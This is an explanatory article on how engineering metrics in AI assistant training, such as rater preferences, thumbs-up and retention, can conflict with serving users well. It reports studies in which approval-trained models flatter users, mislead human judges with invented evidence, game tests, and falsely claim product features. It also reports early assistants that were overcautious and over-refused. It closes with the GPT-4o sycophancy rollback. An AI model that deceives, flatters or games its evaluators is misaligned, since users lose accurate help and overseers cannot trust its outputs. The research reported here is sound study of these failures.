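# Conflicts between engineering objectives and behavioural objectives in deploying AI systems

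## How AI assistants are built and released, and the two kinds of objective

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A large language model, a statistical model of text, produces the replies. Developers revise their assistants several times a year. To tell whether a revision is better than the previous version, they need something they can count, such as how often people prefer the new replies, how often users press a thumbs-up button, how many users come back, or how many tasks the assistant finishes. Users want sound advice, a working program, or company when they feel low, which are much harder to count. A change that improves the counts usually also gives users more of what they want, but sometimes it leaves them worse off.

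OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company takes a model from training to launch. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the update was too eager to please.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers start with pre-training, in which they train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model does little except continue the text it receives. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. When prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling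 law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from examples of good replies that people or existing models wrote. This teaches it to respond to a question instead of continuing it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes one or more replies. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, the reward signal, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

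Everything depends on where the number comes from. A program can check the answer to a maths problem. No program can check whether a reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation was a good one, so developers show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict the choice. This second model is the reward model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training an assistant to produce replies that score highly on it. In the standard form, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the scores *r* of replies A and B fix the predicted chance that a person prefers A:

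P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The score therefore measures which of two replies people would choose on a screen, and doesn't measure what happens to those people afterwards.

A reward model's score is a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Lambert describes what happens when training leans on a proxy too hard. The score keeps rising, while the real quality of the replies rises for a time and then falls. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty for drift:

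training reward = reward model's score − λ × drift

Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty limits how far training can optimise for the proxy, but does not make the proxy more accurate. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is itself a learned model.

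Developers combine several reward signals. OpenAI says its own cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. The company last revised the Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The resulting assistant is shaped by the choice of signals and by their relative weights, which OpenAI does not publish.

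In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to one training signal. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The third signal, a prediction of whether a user would react to the reply with a heart emoji ("Love"), had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team chose the heart partly because it correlated with user retention. Among users of the Meta AI chatbot, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The models were therefore trained on a prediction of the heart, which was itself a proxy for satisfaction. Han and colleagues say that they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

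### Checks before release

A trained candidate then goes through several kinds of test. Offline evaluations, which involve no live users, run the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also spend hours talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations check for dangerous behaviour, and a bad enough result is launch-blocking, meaning that it stops the release. In May 2025 OpenAI said these blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but it measured faults such as hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to block a launch.

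If the candidate still looks good, a small number of users receive it in an A/B test, where users are randomly given one of two versions and the developer compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which of two replies users prefer side by side, and patterns of use. A good result leads to general release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar routine, with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a first deployment to small "canary" groups.

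The two main patterns of use are engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Han and colleagues counted a user as retained if they were active between eight and fourteen days after first trying the product.

Reward models can also serve as offline tests. Across ten successive versions of Meta's assistant, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version later received from live users. The score was therefore a very good predictor of hearts, but the correlation does not show whether it also predicts people being better off.

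### Engineering objectives and behavioural objectives

An engineering objective is a quantity that a development team measures and tries to raise or, for delays and costs, to lower. A behavioural objective is a stated aim for how a system should act towards people and affect them. Common examples pair up roughly as follows.

| Engineering objective | Behavioural objective that it partly tracks |
|---|---|
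| Preference score from human raters | Replies are accurate and fit this person's situation |
| Thumbs-up rate | The assistant is honest, including when the truth is unwelcome |
| Daily or weekly retention | People return because the product does them good, and can manage without it |
| Task success rate | The assistant does what the user meant, without harm to others |
| Short waiting time | The answer comes quickly and is still right |

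The division between the two kinds of objective can shift. Once someone builds a good test of honesty, a team can try to raise the honesty score. The score then serves as a proxy for honesty, like the other metrics that teams optimise.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict is a change to a system that raises the measured quantity but worsens the effect on people. A change that harms users and also lowers thumbs-up rates is not a conflict, and the ordinary release process has a fair chance of stopping it. A conflict is harder to stop because the number the team relies on has improved.

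In Meta's live A/B test, which used at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 1 per thousand messages to 1.28. It also scored 16% lower on the helpfulness reward model, and its safety score fell. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished.

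The lighter weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. Han and colleagues reasonably prefer this version, but the gain is uncertain. Their 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the true range is probably wider because the interval treats every prompt as independent although the test randomised users. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, so strictly the experiment shows one engineering objective rising as others fall. The needless goodbyes are more direct evidence of worse treatment, though the harm is fairly mild.

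Several other kinds of failure look like conflicts between objectives from the outside. Misuse requires a person who sets out to do harm, as when someone asks an assistant for help with a cyberattack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates misuse from misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and argues that ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can greatly reduce mistakes because there is no adversary. A conflict between objectives has no adversary either, but testing helps only if the tests measure the effect in question, because a test that measures the proxy instead will pass the change.

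A plain error is a fault that serves nobody's purpose. In August 2025, for example, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The fault did not come from a trade-off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in more general terms. It treats an assistant as answerable to its user, its developer and society, and lists the ways the assistant can favour one party at another's expense, such as the developer at the user's. It puts failures that harm someone and benefit no one in a separate category. Conflicts between objectives belong with the cases of favouring one party, because they improve a result that someone was measuring.

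Real incidents can mix the two. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed. Users disliked the result, and after about a month the company reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff".
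- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, from sessions idle for over an hour, went on clearing it at every turn because of a bug, so that the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- An instruction to keep replies short passed weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations, which Anthropic ran only after the complaints, included one with a 3% drop in performance.

The bug was simply a mistake. The other two changes did involve a conflict between objectives, but only a partial one, because shorter waits also benefit users, and most users stayed on the lower setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible.

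The two kinds of objective can support each other. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and fixing it helps everybody. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.3 Instant update of March 2026 responded directly to user feedback about tone, relevance and flow, and also gave more accurate answers with fewer needless caveats, though its description includes no figures. Han and colleagues found that their objectives mostly agreed. Hearts correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety. They attribute the fall in helpfulness to a fixed amount of training being shared among all the signals, so that training for hearts leaves less for the others. If so, two objectives can compete for training even when they are positively correlated.

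### One reply, a long conversation, a whole population

Suppose a user has a plan for a meal-delivery business in which each box costs more to deliver than customers will pay. He pastes the plan into an assistant and asks what is great about it.

In a single reply, the assistant can praise the branding and leave out the delivery costs. The user is pleased and presses thumbs-up. This is sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or users' interests to tell them what they want to hear. The reply is sycophantic because it omits the fact he most needed. Praise alone would not be sycophantic, since he asked for it and the branding may be good. A reader who knew something about business could spot the omission from the reply alone.

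The fault is harder to locate over a long conversation. He comes back over three weeks for a logo, then a list of suppliers, then a draft letter of resignation from his job. Each reply may be defensible on its own, but together they have led him towards a decision that nobody examined. Training signals of the kind described above do not easily capture this. Meta's heart predictor took in up to ten turns of earlier conversation but scored a single reply. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder to model.

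When an assistant has millions of users, the same habit also affects people who never use it. If it praises every plan, more weak businesses open and fail, and the losses fall partly on relatives who lent money and staff who took jobs there. Lenders receive many confident, well-written proposals and have a harder time telling good from bad. An A/B test compares one group of users with another, so it doesn't measure lenders' losses. Gabriel and colleagues call for more study of the effects that build up over long-term use and of the effects on society. They also identify a distinct risk that developers will put users ahead of non-users when the harm is spread thinly enough.

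## Helpfulness as a score given by raters

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and Anthropic then trained its models towards that definition. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and suggests a different approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence. For example, when it says it is 80% sure, it is correct 80% of the time. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues called these criteria subtle and ambiguous and expected them to conflict. They held whoever deploys an assistant responsible for how the criteria are defined.

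Helpfulness and honesty are behavioural objectives, and they have no unit of measurement. The team based its score on choices people made in the chat window it used for experiments. The window showed two replies to each message, and the user picked the more helpful and honest one.

### How choices become a score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such choices on a large scale. Crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers deliberately left "helpful" undefined and let the workers use their own judgement. They vetted workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed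 with the workers only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. They had told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

The reward model turns these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, in which a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. So if 73 of 100 raters choose reply A, training pushes the two scores about one point apart, whatever the raters' reasons. Some may have found A more accurate, and others may have liked its tone. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a comparison cannot show that both replies were bad. Bai and colleagues also dropped the comparisons in which a worker had only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, so a moderate preference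 weighed as much as a strong one.

On helpfulness data, the resulting scores predicted workers' choices about as often as the formula implies. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues thought the writers' questions were rather easy. Large models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, so training on ratings did not simply make replies more appealing and less accurate.

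The reward model's worst errors involved honesty. In one test case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other reply is fluent and detailed, but wrongly states that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent reply. It had been trained only on replies written by models, so these replies, which the researchers wrote, were unfamiliar. It is still significant that the error favoured false detail over an admission of ignorance.

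### Helpful against harmless

Bai and colleagues gathered the harmlessness data separately. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two replies so that the reward model could learn to score it lower. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data recognised the less harmful reply much less often than the 50% expected by chance, and one trained only on harmlessness data was also well below chance at recognising the more helpful reply. Both did worse than chance because, when someone asks for help with a robbery, the more obliging reply is the more harmful one.

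Early assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data tended to be overcautious. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and gets a very good harmlessness score, and because workers had only marked the worse reply, the data held few examples of a thoughtful answer to a bad request. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Larger reward models also performed better on the mixture. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten reduced the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. Some of the conflict therefore came from the method of measurement, and better data and larger models reduced it.

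### What a rater cannot see

The trade-off between helpful and harmless was at least visible, because the team had measured both. Other effects leave no trace in the ratings. Someone who compares two replies to the man with the meal-delivery plan sees two pieces of text, and usually does not see:

- whether the claims in them are true, unless the rater stops to check;
- whether the advice worked, which may take months to emerge;
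- what the man does next, such as resigning from his job;
- who else is affected, such as the relatives who lend him money.

The rater has to guess at all of this from how the replies read. Researchers have looked at whether guessing leads raters to favour replies that agree with the user and to approve wrong answers that sound right.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from those labels alone. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's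 beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that a reply would be preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared replies that endorsed a user's misconception with replies that corrected it, using 266 misconceptions they had written or collected. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of 2023, scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This was partly due to a reasonable preference against bare corrections. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, although on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but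 less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to agree, so this stress test is weak evidence about everyday replies.

More recent work supports a weaker version of the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the same data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Counting agreeable replies without considering whether the user is right will therefore overstate the problem.

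Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked when sycophancy enters a model. They tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether the model abandons a correct answer under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the pushback test, it lowered the score for two of the three models.

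Some of the largest changes came at other stages of training. On the advice benchmark, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a later round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

These results make it unlikely that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of this kind, but ratings may still contribute. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used pairs of replies directly, without the long optimisation against a reward model that RLHF involves. The results also don't cover thumbs-up data from live users. Supervised examples often come from existing models, and if those models had already been through preference training, the examples may reflect raters' preferences. Yang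 and colleagues' design can't exclude this. Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out, which did not happen. Both sets of findings fit better with ratings failing to remove sycophancy than with ratings creating it.

### Wrong answers that convince

Agreement is only one way for a wrong reply to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. The study used tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

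The reading task used RLHF with two reward models. One was general and trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena users, who compare replies from two unnamed models. The other was task-specific and trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated answers and arguments of this type. The programming task had too little human data for a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

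| | Rise in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task, the models learned to make consistent arguments for wrong answers, supported by invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests people thought to run. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program it replaced had passed 58% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

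The reward is the likely cause. In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, and the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Carelessness doesn't explain the effect, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RLHF can produce this effect, but not how strong it is in today's assistants.

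### Judging a reply in hindsight

Wen's judges could in principle have worked out the right answer from what was in front of them, but someone rating advice often can't, because whether the advice is good depends on what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. A person who rates a conversation as it ends is predicting how things will turn out, and much of the information behind that prediction came from the assistant. The assistant can therefore raise its rating either by being useful or by making the person too optimistic.

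The experiment simulated a shop in which a customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the products' specifications. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best buy scores 1. A larger language model played the customers and rated the conversations. When training used ratings from the end of the chat, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products did not have, and satisfaction climbed steadily while true utility fell below zero.

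Liang and colleagues addressed this by delaying the rating until the system had shown the simulated customer a plausible outcome of the purchase. A false promise no longer raises the chatbot's rating, because what the chatbot says doesn't affect whether the television has 8K resolution. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on delayed ratings.

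| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shopper's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary rating scheme would collect only the figures in the top row, where the worse chatbot is very slightly ahead. However, the set-up made deception unusually easy, because shoppers picked from a fixed menu of questions and had no reviews or shop display to consult. The ratings used in training also came from a language model instead of people. The size of the gap is specific to this artificial shop, but the experiment shows that two systems can receive almost the same immediate ratings while differing greatly in what they do for people.

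### What happens when training pushes harder

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold, or true, score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised replies against the smaller models, and tracked how the true score changed.

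One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its starting point with the KL divergence, the same quantity that the drift penalty uses:

KL = average of log( p_new(reply) / p_start(reply) ), taken over replies from the new system

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new system and the starting model give to the same reply. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new system favours replies that the old one would rarely have written. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score follows:

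true score = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1, which are illustrative values and not measurements:

| Distance d | Replies sampled per prompt (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 (the peak) |
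| 10 | about 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

At d = 10 all the improvement is gone, although the reward model's own score has kept rising. The middle column shows that with these values nobody could reach the peak by sampling. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 replies per prompt, a distance of about 3.2. They chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results beyond that. Small reward models have a larger b, so their peak comes at a shorter distance. Reinforcement learning can reach greater distances than sampling. Bai and colleagues report that the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, which allows distances of up to 10. The true score under reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, d × (a − b × log d), with different constants.

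Two effects produce the curve. Any proxy contains some noise, so picking the replies with the highest scores partly selects for errors that raised the score. In the simple cases that Gao and colleagues analyse, noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts but never turns them into losses. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

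Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How far the remedies go

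Developers do not have to train past the peak. The drift penalty described earlier discourages it, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not give a better true score at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers also cannot observe the true score, so they need another way to tell when to stop. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised the assistant against one and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This check is an easy way to detect faults peculiar to one reward model, but it will miss mistakes that raters make consistently, because those will be in both halves.

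Larger reward models and more comparisons also help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers can't use their formulas to calculate how many more ratings would produce a given improvement. Fresh ratings are another remedy. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models about once a week on choices between the newest assistant's replies, which an old reward model judges least accurately. With the total amount of data held equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture that included fresh data.

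All of these measures bring the reward model closer to the raters, but they can't narrow the gap between what raters choose and what is good for the user. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves that gap out. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, true utility declined steadily as training on immediate ratings went on. Stopping sooner would have limited the damage, but there was no peak at which to stop.

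Using better raters addresses this gap more directly, but the results are mixed. Wen and colleagues trained a task-specific reward model on the judgements of people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training against that model still raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 41% to 65%. The control run, which rewarded correctness itself, did work. Developers can do the same where a program can be run or a sum checked. Most advice cannot be checked this way, and the nearest substitute is a rubric written by experts.

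A signal for the missing quality can be easy to add. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the replies it then picked were consistently less sycophantic. To measure the remaining room for improvement, they also had the ordinary reward model choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some prompts produced no truthful reply. Extra signals can also conflict with one another, as helpfulness and hearts did in Meta's experiment.

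Hindsight ratings come closest to measuring what the user cares about, and in the human study they barely lowered immediate satisfaction. They require either an outcome that arrives soon or a good enough simulation of it. A buyer can tell within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution, but whether a man should have left his job to deliver meals may take years to settle and depends on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture situations with so many stages, and they leave more elaborate simulations to future work.

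## User approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can train a model on paid raters' comparisons of replies or on users' reactions. A user who presses thumbs-up is reacting to a reply they asked for, usually within seconds and without seeing an alternative. These reactions cost the developer nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that satisfied users tend to use a product more, so training for their approval also benefits the developer commercially.

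Users know some things that raters don't, such as whether the program ran or the recipe worked. But their approval is in some ways a worse measurement than a rater's score. Few users press the button, as with the hearts in Meta's test, and those who do are probably more pleased or more annoyed than the rest. Users also have a stake in the answer, which raters don't. The man with the meal-delivery plan wants to hear that it will work because his own money is at stake.

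The assistant also usually has some information about the user, from the conversation or stored memories, but normally has none about the rater. Williams and colleagues point out that training on raters' scores can therefore only teach a model what pleases raters on average, while training on users' reactions can teach it what pleases a particular kind of person.

### The April 2025 update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users and withdrew it within days. The company's two posts explaining what happened are the main source on how it trained the model. Most of what is known about the disagreement inside the company comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former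 employees, some of them anonymous.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say what the primary signal measures. It also says that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

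Four employees told the reporters that the version chosen, known internally as HH, stood out among the handful of candidates that reached A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily, which by then was an important measure for the product team. OpenAI confirms that users who tried the update seemed to like it and that its offline evaluations generally looked good.

The accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy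 and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, but they give different impressions of what the people who approved the launch had heard.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic, according to the reporters, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers, and it launched the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a release.

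The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

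The published evidence doesn't show that the A/B test mismeasured what users like. The reporters say that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but the average user may have gone on liking it, and OpenAI has not said whether thumbs-up or return rates fell once everyone had it. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead, which would catch flattery only if users tired of it.

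### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI said that the restored version gave more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, an update from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers GG as well as HH. OpenAI did not go back further because removing GG would have removed its gains in mathematics, science and coding along with its sycophancy.

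GG's sycophancy also makes the cause harder to identify. The reporters write that on the Monday OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI writes more cautiously that several changes contributed to the shift and that the thumbs signal "likely" amplified it. If the signal was first used in HH, it can't explain why GG was already sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback as a routine part of teaching its models, so earlier versions may have learned from it in some other way.

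Retraining HH without the thumbs signal would help to separate the causes, but OpenAI doesn't describe such an experiment in either post. The most likely explanation is that the signal strengthened a tendency the model already had. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that small open models were sycophantic before any preference training.

### How much weight tips the balance

Simple arithmetic shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Suppose the assistant can answer the man with the meal-delivery plan frankly, by pointing out the delivery costs, or can flatter him. The primary signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the rewards are:

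frank reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering reply wins once thumbs carry more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | Frank |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | Equal |
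| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 | Flattering |

The primary signal scores the frank reply higher in every row. Suppose also that two teams each propose moving 20% of the weight to approval. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead and so passes its test, but both together put the flattering reply ahead. So OpenAI's claim that its changes looked good individually but went wrong in combination is at least arithmetically plausible.

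The threshold varies by conversation. It equals the frank reply's lead on the primary signal divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on thumbs, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the man had already quit his job and badly wanted good news, the flattering reply might lead by 0.7 on thumbs, and the threshold would fall to 30%. Raising the weight on approval therefore changes the assistant's behaviour first in conversations where people most want to hear yes, or where the primary signal barely distinguishes the replies.

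These scores are invented. OpenAI doesn't describe the changes to memory and fresher data as reward signals, so the real interaction was probably more complicated than a weighted sum.

### Learning whom to flatter

HH's flattery was easy to notice because it was so general. A model trained on approval might instead behave well with nearly everyone and badly with a few people who reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested this on simulated users, since repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

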